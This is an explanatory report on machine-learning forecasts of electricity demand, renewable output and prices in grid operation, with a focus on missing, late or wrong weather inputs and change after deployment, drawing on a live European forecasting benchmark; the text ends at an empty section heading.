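# AI forecasts in power grid operation: missing inputs and change after deployment

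## What are grid forecasts used for, and what inputs do they need?

Power grid forecasts cover electricity demand, wind and solar output, and electricity prices, from a few minutes to a year ahead. Grid companies use them to keep supply secure at a reasonable cost, and traders use them to decide what to buy and sell. The Alan Turing Institute's *Short-term forecasting in low-carbon energy systems* describes machine learning as current best practice. A program fits a model to past records of weather, consumption and production, then applies it to new inputs. The weather forecast fed into the model can arrive late, lack some values or be wrong, and the power system keeps changing after the model goes into service.

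### Why the grid needs forecasts

The wires of a power grid store practically no energy, so generators must always supply as much power as consumers use. If they supply too little, the frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) drops, and a large enough drop makes protective equipment disconnect customers. Operators can't wait for a shortfall before reacting, because many fuel-burning power stations need hours to start and can change their output only gradually. They therefore make most decisions ahead of time, as *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) explains, and the accuracy of their forecasts limits how good those decisions can be.

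The system operator keeps supply and demand in balance on the transmission grid and publishes official forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists forecasting demand and supply among the core duties of the Texas operator, which manages about 90% of the state's load (the industry term for demand). About a day ahead, forecasts determine which power stations should start. Closer to delivery, they determine how much each running station should produce and how much reserve (capacity on standby in case something goes wrong) the operator should hold. If the forecast flows would overload a line, the operator pays plants on one side of it to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more, which is called redispatch.

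In Great Britain, the grid operator holds reserve power to cover poor solar forecasts. Solar panels mostly feed local distribution networks, where the national control room cannot see their output. According to *Innovation in Action* (2026), a page from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the control room therefore keeps other power stations ready in case clouds arrive, particularly in spring and autumn, when the weather is less predictable.

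Companies that buy and sell electricity also need forecasts. A wind farm owner needs to know tomorrow's output to sell it, and a retailer has to buy what its customers will use. Battery owners care mostly about how prices will rise and fall, since they earn money by charging in cheap hours and discharging in expensive ones. In Switzerland and many other European countries, these companies belong to balance groups, accounts in which planned and actual flows are supposed to match. Swissgrid, the Swiss system operator, reports that rapid growth in solar power has made forecasting a major challenge for these groups, and that gaps between their forecasts and real output make the grid harder and more expensive to run.

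Much of the trading happens in the day-ahead market, a daily auction of electricity for each period of the next day. *Leveraging Asynchronous Cross-border Market Data for Improved Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Mascarenhas, De Blauwe and colleagues, 2025) describes its main rule, "pay as clear", under which everyone trades at the price of the highest accepted bid. European day-ahead auctions used to set a price for each hour and now set one for each quarter-hour, so a forecast for an ordinary day contains 96 prices.

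### Who uses AI forecasts already

New England's system operator has used neural networks for more than 20 years to forecast demand up to seven days ahead, according to the October 2025 talk *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (Zheng, 2025). It aims for an error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec put deep neural networks into production for demand forecasting in October 2023 after five years of research, Verdict reports. Britain's control room now uses Quartz Solar, a tool from the non-profit Open Climate Fix that combines satellite images with weather data. Its forecasts extend up to 36 hours ahead and inform decisions on reserve, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*.

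Newer deployments often replace the weather input as well as the model that uses it. On 3 September 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, was deploying WeatherNext 2 for its demand forecasts. WeatherNext 2 is a machine-learned weather model that produces hundreds of scenarios, up to 15 days ahead, in under a minute. According to Utility Dive, the utility's chief financial officer said that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast changes the demand forecast by about 100 megawatts (MW). She also described savings that the utility expects but has not yet achieved.

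Belgium's system operator, Elia, takes part in a platform that scores live wind and solar forecasts from outside forecasters. *Collaborative Forecasting Platform* (Carstens, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports on the platform's first year.

### Target history and covariates

Forecasters can use two kinds of data, target history and covariates. Target history is the past values of the quantity being forecast, such as last month's demand. Covariates, which many papers call "exogenous inputs", are all the other inputs. Some are known long in advance, such as the hour, the weekday and public holidays. Others are themselves forecasts, mainly of temperature, wind speed and sunshine. Price forecasts use forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, which in turn depend on the weather forecast, so an error in the weather forecast affects all of them.

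The best recent evidence on which inputs each forecast target needs comes from a live contest, *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026). Since 2 October 2026 it has run dozens of forecasting models every day on price, wind, solar and demand, in what are now six European market zones. Ten of the models run twice, once with only 28 days of target history and once with covariates added. The weather covariates come from 153 places, weighted by nearby wind or solar capacity or, for demand, by population. The table shows how much adding covariates changed the error over the first 32 days.

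| Target | Main covariates | Change in error when the model receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | wind speed forecasts at turbine sites | 64% to 73% lower |
| Solar | sunshine and cloud forecasts | 48% to 61% lower |
| Price | forecasts of demand, wind and solar; gas and carbon prices | 15% to 34% lower |
| Demand | temperature, calendar | from 13% lower to 31% higher |

Four weeks of wind output contain almost no information about tomorrow's wind. But demand repeats daily and weekly, so most of it can be predicted from its own history. October is a mild month with little heating or cooling, so weather data would probably improve the demand forecast more in January.

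The 31% increase in demand forecast error came from TimesFM 2.5, a Google model that cannot take covariates directly. Genov and colleagues added them through a simple regression fitted on 28 days of data, which extrapolated badly. The history-only floor is the error of a model that uses the target's history and no covariates. A forecast with covariates should not do worse than this floor, but this one did.

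Electricity price forecasts use gas and carbon prices because a gas-fired plant often makes the highest accepted bid. Genov and colleagues estimate such a plant's cost of producing one megawatt-hour (MWh) as the gas price divided by the plant's efficiency, 0.52, plus the carbon price times 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At invented prices of €30 per MWh for gas and €70 per tonne for carbon, the cost is about €84.

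### One day-ahead timetable

A covariate is useful only if it is available when the forecaster needs it. Bids for the next day are due by noon, a deadline called gate closure. Forecasters set an earlier cut-off and use no data that arrives after it. Genov and colleagues set theirs at 11:30, which leaves half an hour to run about forty models.

| Local time, day before delivery | Event |
|---|---|
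| 10:00 | Deadline for system operators' demand forecasts |
| 11:30 | Cut-off: weather runs, market data and measurements up to about 10:30 |
| 12:00 | Gate closure |
| Early afternoon | The auction's prices normally appear |
| 16:15 | The French operator, RTE, publishes its wind and solar forecasts |
| 18:00 | Legal deadline for all system operators' wind and solar forecasts |

The weather data available at 11:30 are already several hours old. In numerical weather prediction (NWP), a supercomputer starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and uses physics to calculate how it will change. Weather services start a new run a few times a day, at fixed hours in universal time (UTC), and publish it some hours later. Genov and colleagues measured these delays, added a margin, and got 3.5 hours for ICON-EU, the German weather service's European model, and 7 hours for both the American GFS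 and the IFS of the European weather centre ECMWF.

In summer, 11:30 in Brussels is 09:30 UTC, exactly when the 06 UTC run of ICON-EU becomes usable. For GFS and IFS, the newest usable run is the one from 00 UTC, available since 07:00 UTC. Their 06 UTC runs become usable only at 13:00 UTC, or 15:00 in Brussels, three hours after bidding has ended. Winter time gives an extra hour, but the newest usable runs are the same. Even when the 00 UTC runs of GFS and IFS arrive on time, their forecasts must extend 22 to 46 hours ahead to cover the delivery day (23 to 47 hours in winter).

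Grid operators have until 18:00 to publish their day-ahead wind and solar forecasts. Several price forecasting studies have used these forecasts as inputs although, as Genov and colleagues point out, they appeared six hours after the auction closed. No bidder could have achieved the accuracy these studies report. A few operators publish earlier, including Elia, whose forecast is due at 11:00, so researchers have to check the publication time for each zone.

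Bidders can also use prices from auctions that close earlier in the day. In early 2025, some auctions in Germany, Austria and Switzerland closed at 10:15 or 11:00 and published their prices before noon. When Mascarenhas and colleagues added those prices to the inputs, their forecasts improved by 22% for Belgium and by 9% for the Swedish zone they studied.

### The main families of models

Linear regression forecasts with a weighted sum of the inputs. With hundreds of inputs the weights become unreliable, so price forecasters often use the LASSO, which penalizes the size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Ridge regression uses a milder penalty that shrinks the weights without setting them to zero.

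Boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees. Each tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as "is the forecast wind speed above 8 metres per second?", and the fitting procedure builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM is a common software package for building them.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear function after each layer. This lets it represent curved relationships, such as demand that rises in both cold and hot weather. It usually needs a lot of data and careful tuning.

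Time-series foundation models are neural networks pre-trained on many series from many fields, and they can forecast a new series without training on it ("zero-shot"). Google trained TimesFM on 100 billion data points, according to Za'ter and Hodge. Early models mostly took only past values of the series being forecast. Newer ones, such as Amazon's Chronos-2, also accept covariates for the period ahead.

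No type of model was best at every task in the live results of Genov and colleagues. Foundation models with covariates mostly matched or beat a LightGBM model fitted on 28 days of the same weather data. A second LightGBM model, fitted on two years of data, matched the wind and solar forecasts that the Belgian and Dutch operators publish before gate closure, while the two best foundation models had 16% and 22% more error. For demand, LightGBM had 22% more error than the operators' forecasts, and the same two foundation models had only 4% to 6% more. These results cover only about a month of autumn weather.

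### Measuring the error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a forecast's errors, whether the forecast was too high or too low. Suppose demand in four successive hours is 100, 120, 110 and 90 MW, and the forecast was 104, 114, 110 and 96 MW. The errors are 4, 6, 0 and 6 MW, so the MAE is 4 MW. NESO's solar project reported an MAE of 233 MW for its new national forecast up to two hours ahead, compared with 650 MW for the old one.

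An MAE in megawatts is hard to compare across countries of different size, so forecasters divide it by the error of a naive forecast, such as the value at the same time one week earlier. If last week's values were 92, 108, 118 and 102, the naive forecast misses by 8, 12, 8 and 12, or 10 on average, and the model's MAE of 4 gives a relative error of 4/10 = 0.4. Over several days, forecasters should sum the errors before dividing. Suppose the naive forecast misses by 1 on the first day and 40 on the second, while the model misses by 2 and 10. The average of the two daily ratios is 1.125, which makes the model look worse than the naive forecast. The ratio of the sums is 12/41, or about 0.29.

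By this measure, later information clearly improves forecasts. In Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany, the operators' final forecasts, published after gate closure, had relative errors of 0.118 for wind and 0.285 for solar. On the same days, the best models in the live contest, which were limited to the 11:30 inputs, had errors of 0.143 and 0.333. The operators may also have better data about their own plants, so later publication may not explain the whole gap.

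Quantile loss scores a quantile forecast, which is a forecast of the value that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. For probability τ, forecast q and outcome y, the loss is τ × (y − q) if the outcome lies above the forecast and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it lies below. If the 90% quantile forecast for demand is 110 MW, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 when demand is 120 MW and 0.1 × 10 = 1 when it is 100 MW. Because forecasting too low is penalized more heavily, the average loss is smallest when the forecast is a level that demand exceeds only one time in ten. Operators need this kind of forecast to decide how much reserve to hold. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

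### Missing inputs and changing systems

Missingness is the absence of an input when the forecast must be made, whatever the cause. Statisticians classify it by what the absence depends on. An input is missing at random if the chance of its absence depends only on things the forecaster can still observe. For example, a weather provider that does maintenance every Tuesday morning delivers files late more often on Tuesdays, but no more often on windy Tuesdays than on calm ones. An input is missing not at random if the chance of its absence depends on the missing value itself. For example, a storm that cuts the data link to a wind farm removes the highest wind speeds from the record. Replacing the lost readings with a typical value then underestimates the wind on the days when it matters most.

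Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Sometimes only the inputs change, becoming unlike most of the data the model was built on. The *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the American Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), notes that modern demand forecasts are accurate on average but can perform poorly in extreme events such as Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. People use more heating in any cold spell, but the model has had few comparable days to learn from.

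In concept drift, the relation between inputs and target changes, so the same weather on the same weekday leads to a different outcome. Rooftop solar panels have this effect because households that produce their own power take less from the grid. Genov and colleagues report that on a sunny midday in the Netherlands, demand in the transmission operator's own series is about 6 gigawatts, while total consumption is about 17. A model fitted before the panels went up would forecast demand near 17 gigawatts for a sunny weekday in May until somebody refitted it.

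## How do inputs come to be missing, late or wrong in daily operation?

Day-ahead forecasters fix their inputs shortly before noon, so a weather file that arrives at 12:05 is useless for that day's bids. Before each run, a program can make an availability check, which tests whether every input has arrived and, if carefully written, whether any values are missing. This check catches only some of the faults that occur in practice. The table sorts these faults by what the forecaster sees at the cut-off.

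| Fault | What the forecaster sees | Does an availability check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No file | Yes |
| Late | No file yet, though one arrives later | Yes |
| Partly filled | A current file with blanks in it | Only if the check counts the values |
| Stale | A complete file from an earlier run | Only if the check reads the run's start time |
| Silently wrong | A complete, current file with false numbers | No |
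| Redefined | A complete, current file whose numbers now measure something else | No |

### How EnergyBench records its inputs

Much of the evidence comes from EnergyBench, the live contest described above. At the 11:30 cut-off its server takes one snapshot of all the inputs, and every model runs on that snapshot. The server locks the forecasts before gate closure and never scores a run that finishes after the lock. On 4 November 2026 all the models together needed 17 minutes to forecast all 24 series on a small four-core machine.

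The organisers freeze and publish the snapshot with a log of what went into it, so anybody can rerun a forecast on the inputs it had that morning, including any blanks. They also run all the models themselves, so when an input is faulty, every model that uses it gets the same faulty values on the same day, and the scores show which models' forecasts get worse.

### Absent and late inputs

A power cut at ECMWF's site in Bologna on 28 June 2026 disrupted the service that sends its forecasts to customers. Most services were running again the next day, according to ECMWF (2026). A forecaster notices an outage like this quickly because the download fails.

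A delay does the same damage if it lasts past the cut-off. On 12 February 2025, connectivity problems at ECMWF held up the run that starts at 12 UTC. *ECMWF 12z Delays* (2025), a log that the forecasting firm Commodity Weather Group kept for its clients, records that delivery ended at about 18:35 New York time (23:35 UTC), more than eleven hours after the start of the run. EnergyBench allows seven hours for the same weather model, including a safety margin. If the 00 UTC run had been equally late, European bidders would have received it at 12:35 Brussels time, 35 minutes after gate closure.

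Sometimes the fault lies between the weather service and the forecaster. From 14 to 16 March 2026, the energy forecasting platform Rebase Energy lacked the latest ECMWF forecasts while its staff worked to fix the download, according to IsDown's *ECMWF HRES forecast delay* (2026), a copy of the company's outage notices. In the same week, an outage at the Canadian weather service itself delayed its 12 and 18 UTC runs, as Edouard (2026), who manages the service's open data, told users in *delays in the MSC Datamart products*.

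Most machine-learned weather models have the same weakness, because they start from a state of the atmosphere that a forecasting centre has calculated with a physics-based model. On 10 September 2025 ECMWF failed to deliver that starting state for 12 UTC. WindBorne Systems' *Previous incidents* (2025) records that the company's ensemble (a set of alternative forecasts for the same period) was late as a result, while its single-scenario forecasts were on time.

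Each additional provider makes it more likely that some data will be missing on a given day. Google's flood forecasting system takes weather data from four providers (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2025, *How to deal with missing input data*). If each provider failed independently on 2% of days (an invented figure), at least one would be missing on about 8% of days, but all four would almost never fail together. EnergyBench uses weather models from three separate centres, but its server downloads all of them through one provider, Open-Meteo. If Open-Meteo were down on 2% of days, all three models would be missing on those days.

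Measurements go missing as well. EnergyBench takes most of its records of output and demand from a public platform run by ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators. In September 2026 the platform lacked 12% of the quarter-hourly values for Belgian wind, or about three and a half days, and 2.6% of those for French wind, or about 19 hours. Genov and colleagues fetch the missing values from the operators' own websites and record the source of every value. The platform has published only part of the Danish demand data since 10 October, so they could score forecasts of Danish demand for only twelve days.

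A gap in the target history remains in a model's inputs after the outage that caused it ends. EnergyBench's models use the last 28 days of readings, so a missing reading stays in their inputs for four weeks unless it is filled. The flood models that Gauch and colleagues tested use a full year of weather data, so one missing day can disrupt forecasts for the next 365 days.

Market data can also be late. EnergyBench normally scores its price forecasts at 14:45, after the auction, and waits until 20:45 if the prices have not appeared. A delay of a few hours does not affect the next morning's price forecast, because the model needs prices only up to the end of that day, and these are due the previous afternoon. A failure would have to last overnight to remove an input. Bidders who use prices from auctions that close earlier the same morning have much less time to recover from a delay.

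### Partly filled and stale inputs

On six of EnergyBench's first 32 live days (3, 4, 5, 10, 13 and 17 October), Open-Meteo supplied the correct 06 UTC run of the German weather model ICON-EU before the run had finished loading, so some values for the delivery day were missing. All six days fell in summer time, when that run becomes usable only at the cut-off, so the tight timing probably contributed.

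The damage depended on how each forecasting model used the weather data. For each weather variable, EnergyBench's table has a column for each of the three weather models, plus columns for their average, spread and differences. The foundation models receive only the averages and spreads, while the LightGBM and linear models fitted on the weather data receive all the columns.

Suppose ICON-EU, GFS and IFS forecast winds of 9.6, 8.4 and 9.0 metres per second. Their average is 9.0. Without ICON-EU it is 8.7, so a model that uses only the average gets almost the same input as before. A linear model might instead give the three forecasts weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, because ICON-EU was the most accurate in the past. With all three inputs, it estimates a wind speed of 9.2. If the program replaces the missing ICON-EU value with zero, the estimate falls to 4.4. Boosted trees have a similar problem,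 since every split on the missing column sends the case down one branch or the other, whatever the real wind is.

The live results fit this account. On the six days, models built on the averages were barely affected, while models that used each weather model's own columns lost accuracy. Genov and colleagues do not quantify the loss. Averaging also makes the fault harder to find, because the scores of the models that use it look normal.

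Since 19 October EnergyBench has counted the values in each run and rejected the run if any variable is less than 99% complete over the hours from 12 to 48 ahead, which contain the delivery day. The server then tries the download up to five times and, if that fails, uses one of the two previous runs. Six faulty days in 32 is a high rate, but it comes from one provider in one month. A company with a direct feed from the German weather service might see far fewer faulty days.

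An outdated input can be complete, so counting missing values won't detect it. On 13 November 2026 the US National Weather Service had nationwide internet and communications problems, and people looking for rain forecasts or radar images could find outdated information or none at all, according to *Weather Service Reports Nationwide Internet Outage* (2026), an article on MyNewsLA.com. The article is about the general public, but a power forecaster's program would have the same problem if it downloaded whatever file a server offered as the latest. The program can detect an outdated weather run by comparing its start time with the expected one. EnergyBench requests each weather run by its start time and uses an older run only as a deliberate fallback.

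### Wrong numbers and changed definitions

An availability check cannot catch a false value that looks like a real one. EnergyBench found such values in the Danish demand forecasts, which its price models use as an input. On seven days in the western zone and three in the eastern one, the forecast on ENTSO-E's platform ended with a zero at about 11:00 on the delivery day. EnergyBench's program read this as zero demand for the rest of the day, about 13 hours.

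The wrong inputs were zeros, which a check for blank values would accept. A plausibility check, such as a rule that rejects any demand forecast below half of last week's demand, would have caught them. Genov and colleagues corrected the program on 31 October, four weeks after the contest began. They saw no harm in the Danish price forecasts on those days, but they did not rerun the forecasts with correct inputs. Price forecast errors vary a lot from day to day anyway, so the effect of the fault is unknown. Attackers can also corrupt inputs deliberately, and a forged value within the normal range is just as hard to detect.

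Sometimes the numbers are accurate but measure something different from what the forecaster assumes. ENTSO-E's Dutch solar series covers only the panels that the transmission operator meters itself, about 1% of the total. Between 20 September and 7 October 2026, the series implied that Dutch panels produced an average of 0.1% of their maximum output, compared with 10.7% in the national estimate. EnergyBench switched its Dutch wind, solar and demand series to the national estimates in the second week of October and did not score the earlier forecasts.

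The new source then changed too. Up to 12 October, its offshore wind figures came from a calculation for each wind farm, and these were 7% to 27% higher than the metered output it has used since. A model that reads 28 days of this history would receive wind figures that drop in mid-October without any change in the weather, and its input would mix calculated and metered figures for the next four weeks.

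A constant difference in definition does less harm. For two years the Danish operator's day-ahead wind forecast for western Denmark has been about 0.8 times measured output, because the two series cover different things. A price model fitted on those two years can learn the forecast's scale, but it would go wrong if the operator corrected the forecast without notice.

### When a weather service replaces its model

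Weather services improve their models every year or so, and an improvement can make a power forecast worse. Suppose the old weather model forecasts 8 metres per second at a wind farm whenever the true wind is 9. A power model fitted to past data learns to correct for this. If a better weather model then forecasts 9 correctly, the power model still applies its correction and forecasts the output for a wind of about 10. Turbine output rises roughly with the cube of wind speed over much of its range, so the forecast is (10/9)³, or about 1.37, times the actual output.

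The German weather service upgraded its ICON-EU weather model to a finer resolution on 23 November 2022. The forecasting company enercast, in *Improved ICON-EU model may affect forecast quality* (2022), told customers to expect a transition of about three months for all wind farms in the affected region. During that time it collected new data to refit its models, and it warned that it might have to give ICON-EU less weight. The three months is enercast's own estimate, and other companies may need more or less time.

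ECMWF scheduled a major upgrade of IFS, its global model, for 12 May 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026). The next day, the weather company Tomorrow.io reported that a change in ECMWF's data feeds had degraded some of its own forecasts, mainly for days 11 to 14. Tomorrow.io described these forecasts as "still fully functional" in its notice, copied in IsDown's *Changes to ECMWF data feeds affecting forecast products* (2026), so an availability check would have passed them. The company did not name the upgrade as the cause, but the timing suggests it.

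Other changes cause obvious failures. The Meteorological Service of Canada (2026) scheduled a new version of its global model for 26 May 2026, in a new directory, and announced that it would remove the data from the old one. A program that kept reading the old address would find nothing. ECMWF also plans to deliver all its data in a newer file format, GRIB2, from a later upgrade, and its *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts* warns that the change is not optional.

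The largest recent replacement came on 3 November 2026, when the US weather agency NOAA introduced the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS). According to NOAA (2026), it replaces a set of ageing regional models, updates every hour and covers all of North America. One of these models was the North American Mesoscale model (NAM). The National Weather Service's user notice *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) listed the download addresses that would close and pointed to the NAM variables that the RRFS would not produce. The old models were to stop on the day the new one started, so the old and new operational versions never ran side by side.

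The date of the change also moved, from 31 August in the National Weather Service's May announcement to 6 October in the July notice, and the change happened four weeks after that. Anyone who relied on the NAM needed a replacement ready by the first date and had to keep the old version working until the last.

When a weather model is retired, products computed from it stop too. US pilots lost their text tables of wind and temperature at altitude on the day the NAM model was retired, because the tables used its data (AIN, *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3*, 2026). A power forecaster who buys a processed weather product may not know which model it depends on until that model stops.

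### Fewer weather observations

A weather forecast can also get worse because the weather model has less data to start from. By March 2025 the US had reduced or stopped launches at 11 weather balloon sites, about one in nine, according to ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*. The balloons measure temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. In April ECMWF's director general, Florence Rabier, said the balloon data had fallen by about 10%, according to The Standard's *US climate cuts hurting global science*. Power forecasters would see nothing unusual in their files, because the weather model still delivers every value on time.

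It is unclear how much this matters. Mass (2025), in *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, expected very small effects because balloons play a much smaller role than they used to. In January 2026 Rabier's successor, Florian Pappenberger, told AFP that ECMWF had seen "no operational impact" from the announced US cuts so far, according to SpaceDaily. ECMWF runs its own model, so its view deserves more weight than outside predictions, but forecasts for places near the closed sites could still have become less accurate.

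In July 2026, members of Congress wrote to the government that staff shortages were still delaying or cancelling balloon launches (Amo and others, 2026). The letter is openly partisan. Its main example is the tornadoes near Kansas City on 13 April, which followed a morning without balloon launches upstream, but one storm is not enough evidence to tell what the missing balloons would have changed.

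### Why research data hide these faults

Researchers usually test a forecasting model with a backtest, in which the model forecasts past days and they compare the results with what happened. The data they download years later differ from what a forecaster had on the day. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, note that forecasters often have complete data for fitting and testing a model, while in real time some of it is unavailable. Weather data may come out late, and some measurements of output arrive only afterwards. The ICON-EU archive may well contain a complete run for 3 October 2026, even though bidders who used Open-Meteo at 11:30 that day got a run with missing values. A backtest on such an archive overstates the model's accuracy and doesn't show how the model behaves when a value is missing.

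Some backtests also use inputs that did not exist at the cut-off, such as the operators' late wind and solar forecasts described above, or weather runs that started after bidding had closed. A researcher can easily make the second mistake by picking the newest GFS run from the day before delivery, which starts at 12 UTC or later. In summer the 12 UTC run covers the delivery day at lead times of 10 to 34 hours, compared with 22 to 46 hours for the 00 UTC run that a bidder could have used. The shorter lead time makes the forecast look better than any bidder's could have been.

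Measured values cause a smaller version of the same problem, because operators publish provisional figures and revise them later. EnergyBench downloads the wind, solar and demand figures again for up to three days after delivery and rescores a day if the revision exceeds 0.5% of that day's energy. A backtest that uses revised figures gives the model data that wasn't available when the forecast would have been made.

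Even EnergyBench does not avoid the problem completely. Two of its models learn from two years of past data, and its archive of individual ICON-EU and GFS runs does not go back that far. Genov and colleagues filled the earlier period from another archive, matched by lead time, and some of those runs started after the cut-off for the day they describe. This affects only the data used to fit the two models. All the forecasts that EnergyBench scores use inputs frozen at 11:30.

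## How much accuracy is lost when weather inputs are missing or noisy?

Without weather data, a day-ahead wind forecast has roughly three times its usual error, and a solar forecast roughly twice. Price forecasts lose less accuracy. The error of a demand forecast can stay the same or rise by almost half, depending on the place, the season and the model. Noisy weather data usually do less harm than missing data. But if the noise is severe enough, a model that keeps using the data can have twice the error of one that uses only past values of the quantity it forecasts.

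### Missing covariates, target by target

The best estimates come from the ten EnergyBench models that Genov and colleagues ran both with and without covariates. Across all targets, covariates reduced each model's error by 37% to 51%. Dividing 1 by the share of the error that remains shows how many times larger the error is when the inputs are missing. For example, if covariates cut the wind error by 64%, then 36% remains, so the error without them is about 2.8 times as large (1/0.36).

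| Target | Change in error with covariates | Error without covariates, as a multiple of the error with them |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 64% to 73% lower | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Solar | 48% to 61% lower | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Price | 15% to 34% lower | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Demand | from 13% lower to 31% higher | 0.8 to 1.1 |

Belgian wind farms produced between 3.1 and 3.9 gigawatts (GW) until midday on 8 October, and about 1.1 GW by the evening. Using only past output, Chronos-2 extended the recent low output and forecast less than 0.3 GW for the whole day. With weather data, it forecast the high morning output but predicted the evening decline too late. On 14 October, French solar output peaked at 15.8 GW. Chronos-2 forecast 10.6 GW without weather data and 13.8 GW with it. Weather data helped more than usual on both days. In the median wind or solar comparison, Chronos-2's error with weather data was 41% of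 its error without it.

A bigger model does not make up for missing weather data. Fifteen foundation models, ranging from 3.4 million to 331 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ran side by side for 18 days. Every model that used covariates (additional inputs such as weather) had less error than every model that did not.

Za'ter and Hodge measured smaller gains. In their day-ahead tests, weather data cut the solar error of the foundation model Moirai by about a tenth, from 4.03% to 3.65%. Two older types of neural network gained almost nothing, so the measured gain also depends on how well a model can use weather data.

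For demand forecasts, adding covariates changed the error of the seven EnergyBench models that accept them directly by anywhere from a 13% decrease to a 4% increase. The 31% increase came from TimesFM 2.5, which used the 28-day regression described earlier. TimesFM forecast only what the regression left unexplained, and four weeks of data contain few kinds of weather.

Results from a larger test fit this explanation. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested foundation models on 54 energy series, mostly with quarter-hourly values. Covariates raised TimesFM's median next-day error by 15% when the model had one week of history and lowered it by 12% when it had 83 days. But for national and industrial demand, TimesFM's median error over all settings was nearly three times as high with covariates as without, so a forecaster using it there would have done better without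 the weather data.

### The gap to the operators' forecasts

System operators also use weather data, so comparing a model's forecasts with theirs shows how much of the possible accuracy the model reaches. The table gives the results for Google's TimesFM 3.0, which accepts covariates directly, over the 18 days from 16 October to 2 November. An error of 1 equals the error from repeating last week's values. The wind and solar rows cover Belgium and the Netherlands, and the demand row also covers France and Germany.

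| Target | TimesFM 3.0, history only | TimesFM 3.0 with covariates | Operators, before gate closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Solar | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Demand | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Covariates close about 94% of the gap in error between the models and the operators on wind and 90% on solar, but none of it on demand. The choice of model matters much less for wind and solar. Over all eight series, the closest single model, Mistral AI's Timestral, had 11% more error than the operators (95% interval 0 to 23%), Chronos-2 had 20% more, and TimesFM 2.5 had 62% more.

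The demand results differ widely between countries, which the average does not show. The two closest models had 1% to 11% less error than the operators' forecasts in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, but 41% to 59% more in France. French homes use a lot of electric heating, so the French operator may have a better model of how demand responds to temperature, but eighteen autumn days are too few to test that.

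### Why estimates for demand disagree

EnergyBench measured a small effect on demand, but only over one mild month. Until 15 October the demand models also received the operators' demand forecast as an input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weather inputs. Two studies covering a full year in south-west Germany found much larger effects.

*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tests two foundation models on forecasting demand for the next 24 hours in the area of TransnetBW, the system operator for the state of Baden-Württemberg. When temperature, sunshine and a marker for Sundays and holidays were all withheld, the mean absolute error rose from 156 to 214 MW (37%) for Chronos-2 and from 163 to 238 MW (46%) for TabPFN-TS.

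The root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, rose by 56% for Chronos-2. Missing covariates therefore reduced accuracy most on a minority of days. Hertel and colleagues also measured how much each input changed the forecasts. For Chronos-2, past demand accounted for 89% of the change and the three covariates for 11%. But the covariates had a large influence around holidays and when temperature or sunshine differed sharply from the day before, so losing the weather data on a day much like the previous one may make no noticeable difference.

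In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) forecast the net flow on 200 low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply a few dozen homes each, up to four days ahead. Removing the covariates raised the mean absolute error of Chronos-2 from 3.84 to 4.81 kilowatts, or 25%, and that of TabPFN-TS by 21%. Almost all the extra error came around noon, when rooftop panels feed power back into the grid. In one example, Chronos-2 without weather data forecast strong solar feed-in every day, even when there was almost none.

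Without covariates, Chronos-2's 90% prediction interval, the range meant to contain 90% of outcomes, widened from 16.3 to 18.3 kW. The share of outcomes inside it hardly changed, at 88% compared with 90%. The forecasts became less precise, but their stated uncertainty stayed nearly accurate. An operator who plans with the upper end of the range would hold more spare capacity and run short about as often.

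Rooftop solar explains much of the difference between places. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) compared the TransnetBW area and the same feeders with 287 electricity customers in Portugal. Covariates helped in all three cases, but less for the Portuguese customers, whose data end in 2014.

A steady climate also reduces the value of weather data. Cheong, Jiang and Ng (2026), in *Assessing Electricity Demand Forecasting with Exogenous Data in Time Series Foundation Models*, tested forecasts of hourly demand in Singapore and the Australian Capital Territory. At a horizon of 24 hours, adding about 30 variables raised the error of Chronos-2 by 0.5% in Singapore and lowered it by 1.5% in Australia. For a neural network trained from scratch, the added variables raised error by 31% in Singapore and lowered it by 12% in Australia.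 The paper describes input windows of 512 past hours. If the models received no forecast of the coming weather, these results understate the value of weather data.

The German studies probably overstate the accuracy loss. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues used reanalysis data, which reconstructs past weather and isn't available in advance. Kaas and colleagues forecast demand up to four days ahead using weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead. A forecaster using real day-ahead weather data starts with a higher error and so has less accuracy to lose.

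### How much noise makes covariates worse than none

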